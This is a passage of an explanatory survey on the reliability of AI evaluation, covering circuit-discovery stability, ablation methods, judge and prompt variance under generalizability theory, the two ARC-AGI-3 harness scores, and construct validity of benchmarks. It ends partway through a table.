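That claim is slightly too strong for the exact effects. If they follow a bell curve, a connection whose standard deviation is half its mean has an effect of the opposite sign on only about 2% of inputs. The average is then a good guide to whether the connection helps on a given input, but a poor guide to how much. With 100 inputs, the standard error of the average is only 5% of its value.

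Calculating exact effects takes too long in larger models, so most researchers use approximations such as edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once from the network's gradients. With EAP, the standard deviation of an estimated effect across inputs was often larger than its mean. Researchers keep the connections with the largest average effects and drop the rest, so a small change in the averages can move many connections across the cut-off.

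Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 random resamplings of the same inputs. The average *Jaccard index* of two circuits (the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either) was 0.56. They suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections at an index of 0.56, and about 89% at 0.8.

### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

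Even a stable average circuit may poorly describe what a model does on single inputs, or may not be very specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both possibilities with five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions.

For each of 1,000 inputs per task, Li and Subramani ranked the parts of the network by estimated importance and took the top 10% as the circuit for that input. The *task circuit* consisted of all parts that appeared in at least half of the task's input circuits. *Reuse* is the average share of an input's circuit that the task circuit covers. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with single neurons, using two methods to estimate importance. To test how specific the circuits were, they disabled each task's circuit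 and measured how much accuracy fell on that task. They compared this with the average fall on the same task when they disabled the other tasks' circuits instead.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from disabling the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra loss from disabling the task's own circuit, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

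The component circuits were consistent across inputs but hardly specific to a task. On most tasks, disabling a task's circuit lowered performance more than disabling random components of the same number and type. But for circuits found with EAP-IG, disabling the circuit for an unrelated task lowered performance almost as much. A large drop in the addition score therefore doesn't show that a component is specific to addition. A developer who disables such a circuit to remove one ability should expect to damage others.

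The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they covered very little of what the model used on any one input. Different inputs may still rely on many of the same neurons, because reuse counts only neurons above the 50% threshold. If every input used a random 40% of the same pool of neurons, any two inputs would share about 40% of their neurons, but reuse would be zero. Disabling the few neurons above the threshold still did more damage on most tasks than disabling a random set.

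The circuits depended heavily on the method used to find them. The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task. The contrast between components and neurons holds under both methods, but a claim that a particular component belongs to a circuit may not.

### Is variation between inputs harmless?

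Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that variation between single inputs is "largely benign". They mean variation in *unfaithfulness*, a score for how badly a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour:

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_full|

Q is how much the model's preference shifts when the input is altered. For example, changing "books" to "book" shifts the preference from plural to singular verbs. Q_full is this shift in the full model, and Q_circuit is the shift when only the circuit can respond to the input.

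If Q is 0.80 in the full model and 0.70 in the circuit, the gap is 0.10 and U is 0.125. If Q on another input is 0.01 in the full model and 0.05 in the circuit, the gap is only 0.04, but U is 4, because the formula divides by Q_full, which is close to zero. Wu and colleagues found that, on three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, inputs with a small Q_full tended to have a high U but a smaller actual gap.

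This convincingly explains the extreme scores. It doesn't show that the small gaps are harmless, since even a small gap can change the answer on an input where the model rates the right verb only slightly above the wrong one. It also doesn't address the findings of Méloux and colleagues or Li and Subramani, who looked at which parts of the network matter on each input. Their measures don't divide by the model's behaviour on a single input, so they can't become extreme in this way.

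Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used different circuits when they worded the same task with different templates, and they consider this variation serious. On verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. Because people can word a task in countless ways, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. Méloux and colleagues found less variation, with an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing. However, they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single inputs, so both results may be right.

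Low overlap between circuits still doesn't prove that the model works differently on different inputs. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using words that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but each worked about as well on the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests detected the difference.

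This supports a more optimistic view than Wu and colleagues take of their own templates. Several sets of connections may do the same job, and the search may pick one of them more or less by chance. Researchers can check this by testing a circuit from one template on inputs from another. In one case Wu and colleagues report, an intervention that should have made plural verbs more likely on a new input made singular verbs more likely. This shows that a circuit from one input can fail on another, though not how common such failures are.

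### Why the drops don't add up

Ablation deltas show each component's share of the total score only if the components don't interact. People often read them as shares anyway, taking a delta of 10 points to mean that the component contributed 10 points of the total. If either of two tools is enough to solve an item, removing just one makes no difference, so both seem useless. If the item needs both tools, removing either one loses it, so each seems responsible for the whole success.

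*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools on 400 theorems. GPT-5.2 had to translate each theorem into code for the proof checker Lean. The tools let it get error messages from Lean (feedback), look up definitions (search) and ask a specialised model for a draft. It translated 19.75% of the theorems faithfully without tools and 60.5% with all three, a difference of 40.75 points.

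| Tool | Change when added to the model alone | Change when removed from the full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | +41.5 | −24.5 |
| Search | +13.25 | −1.75 |
| Drafts | +4.75 | +1.5 |
| Sum | +59.5 | −24.75 |

Neither column adds up to the actual difference. Search helps on its own but adds almost nothing to the full agent, probably because Lean's error messages already reveal most wrong definitions. Zhang and colleagues summarise its contribution as a *main effect* of 6.8 points, the average gain from adding search to each of the four combinations of the other tools. The four gains are 13.25, 11.5, 1.75 and 0.75 points, so the average isn't close to any of them. A developer should use the gain for the combination of tools the product will have.

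Testing every combination of components soon takes many runs, since ten components have 1,024 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested eight of the 16 combinations of four components, chosen so that interactions between two components wouldn't distort the main effects.

Ranking components takes more data than showing that each one matters. In *YouRA* (2026), removing any of four components from a research agent significantly lowered its score over 30 pairs of model and task. But the four drops did not differ significantly from one another, so the component with the largest drop isn't necessarily the most important.

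### Other parts that compensate

When part of a trained network is disabled, the remaining parts can also change what they do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They disabled one attention layer at a time and measured how each later layer affected the score of the model's preferred answer.

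Disabling an attention layer that supported the answer often caused a later attention layer to support it more strongly. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in score.

A small score drop after removing a component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because later layers can compensate for the loss. A layer's *direct effect* is what it adds to the answer's score while everything else stays fixed, and its *total effect* also includes the reactions of later layers. If a layer adds 10 units directly and later layers make up for 7 of them, removing it lowers the score by only 3. Somebody who wants to remove the layer needs the total effect of 3, but the direct effect of 10 is the better measure of what the layer does in the intact network.

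### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

To remove a component, researchers replace its output with other numbers, because the next layer still needs an input. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, and *mean ablation* uses the output's average over many inputs.

If a component always outputs 5, mean ablation replaces 5 with 5, so nothing changes and the component seems useless. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, which the rest of the network has never received from it, and the model may fail. Both results are correct, because mean ablation tests whether the network needs the component's information about the particular input, while zero ablation tests whether it needs the component's output at all.

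Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that replacing a component's output deletes information about the input and can also distort what later layers compute, for example by making them process the input as a different one. To measure the effect of the deletion with as little of this distortion as possible, they replace the output with the constant that damages performance least. In GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, the median component's loss with this *optimal ablation* was 11.1% of its loss with zero ablation and 33.0% of its loss with mean ablation. For a typical component, then, nearly nine tenths of the harm from zero ablation and about two thirds of the harm from mean ablation came from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

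Optimal ablation may make a component look less important than it is. The search chooses the constant for one task, so the constant can give later layers information about the kind of task, and supplying that information may be part of what the component normally does. The safest way to support a claim about a component's role is to check whether the result holds under a different ablation method. Li and Subramani ran their main experiments with zero ablation and repeated them with mean ablation, and their conclusions about components and neurons stayed the same.

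## How far a result holds beyond the setup that produced it

Few evaluators repeat a benchmark under a second setup, as Li and Subramani did with their ablations. Most use one prompt, one scaffold and one judge, and publish a confidence interval that accounts for random variation between attempts and perhaps in the choice of questions. The interval can't account for the choice of judge, because results from one judge don't show how much judges differ.

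Suppose an AI judge accepts 70% of the model's replies to the company's 200 logged requests. The usual standard error is 3.2 points, and with 1,200 requests it would be 1.3 points. But if this judge's figure is 5 points higher than most judges would give, the extra requests narrow the interval without removing that difference.

### Splitting the variance among items, wordings and judges

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* for this kind of problem in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). The theory treats a score as the result of several choices, such as which items a test contains and who marks the answers. It estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each choice and how much comes from interactions between them. For example, there is an interaction between item and judge if one judge is unusually strict about replies on refunds.

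Suppose m judges each mark the same n replies under w different wordings of the marking instructions. The squared standard error of the overall average is

σ²_I/n + σ²_W/w + σ²_J/m + σ²_IW/(nw) + σ²_IJ/(nm) + σ²_WJ/(wm) + σ²_E/(nwm)

where I stands for items, W for wordings, J for judges, pairs of letters for interactions, and E for everything else. This extends the earlier split between questions and attempts. The terms for wordings, judges and the interaction between them don't contain n, so adding items can't reduce them.

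Here are some invented values for the company's replies, in squared percentage points:

| Source | Variance of a single mark |
|---|---|
| Items, including luck in the reply | 1,300 |
| Wordings | 4 |
| Judges | 25 |
| Item–wording interaction | 100 |
| Item–judge interaction | 400 |
| Wording–judge interaction | 4 |
| Everything else | 267 |

Judges differ in overall leniency by a standard deviation of 5 points (the square root of 25), which accounts for about 1% of the variance of a single mark. But averaging over 200 replies shrinks the item terms and leaves this one untouched, so it makes up 58% of the variance of the average. With one wording, the formula gives these standard errors in percentage points:

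| Judges | Replies | Marks needed | Standard error, this panel and wording only | Standard error, any judges and wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

Adding a second judge reduces the standard error more than adding 1,000 requests does, and it takes 200 extra marks instead of 1,000. With only one judge and one wording, the standard error would still be 5.7 points even with unlimited requests.

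Adding replies also makes the usual interval, which is based only on the fourth column, less likely to contain the average over all judges and wordings. If the errors follow a bell curve, it contains that average 66% of the time with 200 replies and 34% of the time with 1,200, because the interval shrinks much faster than the error.

The smaller standard error is the right one if the company has already chosen one judge and one wording, and only wants to know how many replies that judge will accept next month.

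### Total evaluation error

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applies generalizability theory to AI evaluations and calls the approach *total evaluation error*. The sources of variance are items, prompt wordings, temperature, models or judges, pairwise interactions between these, and repeated calls. In Messing's tests on safety ratings and political labels, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

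The safety test used 141 replies from four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, which funded the work. Three AI judges rated about 94% of the replies safe and disagreed mostly about the rest. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and its interactions with items and prompts for another 29%. Differences between items accounted for 20.8%, and the wording of the prompt by itself for less than 0.5%. The judges' combined share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of the three, so the result didn't depend on a single unusual judge.

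Messing then used the formula to compare 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every call eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. With no increase in budget, using fewer items and more judges lowers the error by only 9%.

These shares don't carry over to other benchmarks. On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, the items accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. Messing excluded it because the wordings have to ask for the same task in the same format. Including it and counting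 the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share for prompt wording to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, but a low figure for prompt sensitivity then covers only wordings that the evaluator considers equivalent. A user who writes a careless prompt may see a much larger effect.

### When more matches gave worse intervals

To test the intervals, Messing had three judges use five prompt wordings to score 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. With 100 matches, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage. With 2,000 matches, their coverage fell to 78%, while that of the corrected intervals stayed at or above 95%.

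This is good evidence against the ordinary intervals, but the test was easy for the corrected ones. The "true" value was the average over the same three judges and five wordings that the corrected method uses, so with enough matches the method's estimate was bound to be close to it. Messing acknowledges that the corrected interval is too wide for this target, since it also allows for new judges and prompts. The test doesn't show how often the interval would contain the average for judges outside the panel.

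Three judges are also very few to estimate how much judges in general differ. If differences between judges are the main source of error, and the evaluator estimates them from three judges, a 95% interval should extend about 4.3 standard errors either way instead of 1.96.

Messing's remedy is a small pilot study. The evaluator has several plausible judges grade the same few items under several wordings, estimates the variances, and uses the formula to decide how to use the remaining budget. On MMLU, a pilot with 30 questions indicated that more questions would help most, so the method used the other 170 questions in the pool before varying the prompt. At larger budgets, its error was about half that of asking each question once with one prompt, which could not improve once the questions ran out.

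On Chatbot Arena, averaging over judges and wordings also raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5. When they compared the two answers directly, the gain was only 1.3 points.

### Scaffolds and small amounts of data

For agents, Messing counts the scaffold as part of the prompt. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models, using six scaffolds, at the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, but Messing's intervals, which allow for the choice of tasks and scaffold, separated none.

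The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models are compared on one scaffold, this interaction alone gives a standard error of about 4.9 points (3.5 × √2) when estimating their difference across scaffolds in general. A model could therefore lead by up to about 10 points just because the scaffold happens to suit it, however many tasks the two models attempt.

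Agent tasks are expensive, so evaluators often have too few results to estimate each scaffold's effect separately. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute designed to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It uses *hierarchical* models, which describe variation at several levels at once, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. Like NIST's mixed model, these are generalized linear models. The framework is Bayesian, so it represents every unknown quantity, including how much scaffolds differ, with a probability distribution. Evaluators can also use it to formally compare statistical models and check whether the results support including a separate effect for the scaffold.

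The hierarchy pulls each scaffold's estimate toward the average, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the company tests an agent with three scaffolds, each on its own 15 randomly chosen tasks, and the agent passes 12, 9 and 6 of them. The pass rates are 80%, 60% and 40%, with a variance of 0.040. Even if the scaffolds were equally good, luck in the tasks and attempts would produce a variance of about 0.6 × 0.4/15 = 0.016. The remaining 0.024, or 60% of the total, is an estimate of the variance due to real differences between scaffolds. The method therefore keeps 60% of each scaffold's distance from the average, giving estimates of 72%, 60% and 48%.

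This is partial pooling again, applied to scaffolds instead of items. It also forecasts 60% for an untried fourth scaffold, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. A full Bayesian analysis would make this forecast even less certain, because three scaffolds are too few to estimate well how much scaffolds vary.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that the score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

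ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the foundation that runs the test, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of the model, explains why the foundation uses two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives all models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation to fit within the model's limit on text.

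Other models also do better with their provider's features, but by different amounts:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

(The standard scores are from Faisal. The foundation's table lists Claude's 97.7% without naming the harness, but it can't be the standard score.)

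GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is strong evidence that the model can work out these games when it has access to its earlier reasoning, so the puzzles themselves don't explain its 70.3% on the standard harness. That lower score is evidence of how well it plays when it has to decide what to write down and then rely on its notes. Which model scores higher depends on the harness, since Claude leads by 10.9 points on the standard one and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 points on the other. The 2.3-point lead is also weak evidence, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run rather than an average.

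The harness can also change how much other settings matter. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Someone who tested only with the adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters on this benchmark.

Mixing the harnesses can also exaggerate progress. In the foundation's table, OpenAI's best score rises from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. GPT-6 scored 62.7% on the standard harness. If that harness stayed the same over the summer, about 55 of the 92 points came from the new model and the other 37 from giving it the adapter.

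### A common setup or the best available one

ARC Prize argues mainly that a common setup allows direct comparison between models from different companies. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under this setup. When OpenAI objected to the foundation's scores in July, ARC Prize replied that official results leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

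A common setup also makes it harder to choose a flattering one. Messing considers a developer who enters 27 private variants of a model in Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best score, as Meta reportedly did with Llama 4. If the variants differ only by noise, the best score will be about two standard deviations above their average. With one AI judge and one prompt in place of human voters, Messing estimates this advantage at 56 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, and at 32 points when scores are averaged over three judges and five prompts.

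OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a case for testing a model with its developer's own settings. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

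OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it looked for these settings after seeing a low one. But it already used both in ChatGPT and Codex, so it didn't invent them for the test. OpenAI is also right that the same software can disadvantage some models more than others. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions the humans had.

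"Best available" has no natural limit, however. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. They report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This accounts for part of the score and could only raise it. Most of the gain probably comes from the scaffold, but the scaffold includes the researchers' insight into how to approach these games, and a company with a different task would have to supply its own insight into that task.

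ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, which is better than choosing one or averaging them. Averaging makes sense for choices that nobody cares about, such as which of several equivalent wordings a judge receives. A scaffold is usually a deliberate choice, and the average of GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, 85%, describes neither setup. A company that will use the model with OpenAI's memory features should look at the adapter score, while one that plans to use its own simple software to switch between providers should look at the standard score.

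## When scores support a claim about a general capability

A company that picks the right harness score for GPT-6.2 Astra still knows only how well the model plays a set of puzzle games. It would rather know whether the model can reason, or find errors in spreadsheets it hasn't been tested on. Claims about such abilities depend on construct validity. A *construct* is something, such as reasoning or honesty, that people can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour.

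### Four steps from a score to an ability

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, proposed treating validity as a matter of argument. On his account, people validate a conclusion drawn from a score, and not the test itself. They write down every inference between the marks and the conclusion, then look for evidence for each one. Suppose a model repairs 80% of 200 broken spreadsheets, and the vendor concludes that it is good at finding spreadsheet errors. In a version of Kane's scheme adapted to AI, the vendor makes four inferences:

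| Inference | How it could fail | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The marks are correct | The grader accepts any file that opens | People check a random selection of the marks |
| The model would do as well on similar items | These 200 happen to be easy | Random selection of items, and the standard error for generalized accuracy |
| The items represent the ability | All the errors are in formulas and none in links between sheets | A definition of the ability, items for each part of it, and results on real work |
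| The model succeeds by using the ability | The repaired files were in its training data | New or reworded items, and a study of the model's mistakes |

Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for the failure of another. If the model remembers the answers to half of the 200 items and has a 60% chance of solving each of the rest, it will score about 80%. A thousand attempts per item would measure that score almost exactly, but the model would repair only about 60% of new spreadsheets.

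The last two inferences are the hardest to check, because there is no answer key for "good at finding errors". In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl suggested working out what else would be true if the test measured the construct, and then checking whether it is. A model that is good at finding errors should also do well at auditing accounts. It should do worse as the errors get subtler, but changing the colour of the cells should make no difference. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the ability, the researchers' theory of the ability may be wrong, or the experiment may be faulty. Because no single result settles the matter, the evidence builds up over many studies.

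### What 445 benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark makers supply this kind of evidence. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same 21 questions about each paper.

Most papers (78%) defined what they wanted to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of these definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from conveniently available data. Relying on such data can leave out part of the ability being measured. For example, students sit the AIME mathematics competition without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score doesn't predict how it handles large numbers. Only 16%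 of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and about half (53%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

These percentages are approximate. Pairs of reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52. For a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer 76% of the time. The percentages also reflect what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

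Bean and colleagues work through one example, GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Its makers wrote the questions from scratch and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't hide good reasoning. But models do significantly worse on a newer set of similar questions, probably because some of the original ones had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths. They are less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning, because its makers didn't explain how school maths relates to logical reasoning.

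### Do tests of the same ability agree?

One of Cronbach and Meehl's predictions is easy to check with existing data. Measures of the same concept should agree with one another (*convergent validity*) and agree less with measures of different concepts (*discriminant validity*). If two reasoning tests rank models in the same order, that is a good sign that both measure reasoning, but not if a spelling test gives the same order too. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out both checks in 1959.

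*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) applied them to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmark makers describe their aims in different ways, so the researchers first gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal". They dropped eight benchmarks on which the models scored too close together or had trouble with the answer format. For every pair of remaining benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models.

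Capability benchmarks mostly passed the convergent check and failed the discriminant one. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly, but so did a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Only summarisation benchmarks ranked the models differently from benchmarks for other capabilities. Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent check. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many correlations between benchmarks of the same property were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are bad, since "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things.

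They also used results on single items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one item response model that assigns each AI model one ability for both benchmarks, and another that assigns it a separate ability for each. They compared how well the two item response models predicted answers they had held back. Their measure, *AUC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

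| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

If knowledge and reasoning were distinct in these data, separate abilities should help most when a pair contains one of each. They help less than they do for two reasoning benchmarks. (*Over-refusal* means turning down harmless requests.)

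How a benchmark marks answers can affect its ranking of models more than its topic does. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal benchmarks that use an AI judge. When Desai and colleagues predicted the correlations between benchmarks from answer format and topic label together, a shared format had about twice the weight of a shared label (0.28 against 0.14).

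They also examined individual benchmarks, including BBQ, which is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy is closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. A typical item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so a better score could come from better reasoning alone.

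The overlap between knowledge and reasoning is weaker evidence that they are the same ability, because the open models in the study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, even though they are different traits. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the general advantage of large models, and suggest that future studies should.

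### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Instead of choosing the labels themselves, researchers can let the correlations suggest them. *Factor analysis* assumes that a few unobserved quantities, the *latent factors*, account for the correlations among many scores. With one factor, the score of model m on benchmark b is

λ_b · F_m + e_mb

where F_m is the model's position on the factor, λ_b is the benchmark's *loading*, or how strongly it depends on the factor, and e_mb is everything else. If all scores have the same scale and the leftover parts are unrelated, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings.

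Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with their eight safety benchmarks. They estimated an ability for each model on each benchmark and analysed the 134 of their 192 models that had complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks mark answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language model as judge |
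| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

Refusal strictness has the best support. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and ability on it correlates with ability on each of the others at about −0.7. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on HarmBench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, while one that refuses nothing would do the reverse. Both would average 50%, so the average of these two benchmarks is a poor measure of safety.

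This also suggests another explanation for the largest gain in the previous table. The shared-ability version that Desai and colleagues used can't represent a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on another. They reversed the marks on some benchmarks for this reason, but don't mention doing so for over-refusal. Refusal and over-refusal may therefore be opposite ends of one trait rather than two separate ones.

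The other two factors are less secure, because each depends on only two benchmarks. The three groups of benchmarks also match the three ways of marking answers, and Desai and colleagues found that a shared marking method can make rankings agree. A shared type of judge wouldn't easily explain why OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction, but a shared method of searching for set phrases might explain much of "contextual harm". "Truthfulness" is also a doubtful name, since Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names only summarise the pattern of loadings, and that they can't tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

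### A factor across models and an ability within one

Even a well-named and well-supported factor might not correspond to anything inside a single model. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden made this objection about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). Researchers calculate a factor from differences between subjects. The factor may explain why some subjects do better than others, but it doesn't follow that the same quantity exists within each of them.

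Suppose every developer adds more code and mathematics to the training data each year. Newer models will be better at both, and a factor analysis will find a single "technical ability" factor. Within a model, writing code and solving equations could still depend on different parts of the network, and extra training on code might improve only the code. Robinson's census figures had the same limitation, because a pattern among states didn't determine the pattern among the people in them. The factors also depend on which models the researchers include. If they analysed a hundred equally strict models, refusal strictness would disappear from the results, although every model would refuse as much as before.

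Borsboom and his co-authors argued that claims about what happens within a subject require data on how that subject varies, but they didn't reject latent factors. Such data are easier to collect for AI models than for people, because a developer can change one thing about a model and test it again. Comparisons between related models already suggest that some abilities can change independently of others. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) found that models' knowledge depended mostly on their size, while training them to write out their reasoning improved their logic and mathematics.

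A company that only needs predictions can reasonably use the factor without a theory of what goes on inside the model, as long as the new model and task resemble those in the analysis. But successful predictions don't prove that the factor exists. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using results from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. A structure with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-back answers with an AUC of 0.95, and so did a structure with six unrelated abilities and no general one. The structure that fitted the correlations best reached only 0.77, so a good fit doesn't guarantee good predictions.

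### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues avoid some of Borsboom's objection by describing what each item demands instead of comparing models with one another. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe. A language model followed their written instructions to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items that demand no more than that level on any other scale. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail an item that demands level 4, however good it is at everything else.

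The ratings can also show whether a benchmark's items represent the ability in its name. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several benchmarks for reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish a good model from a very good one.

To predict single answers, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program separately for each of 15 models. It used the 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. They tested it on items from familiar tasks, from tasks they had held back, and from whole benchmarks they had held back:

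| Items to predict | AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
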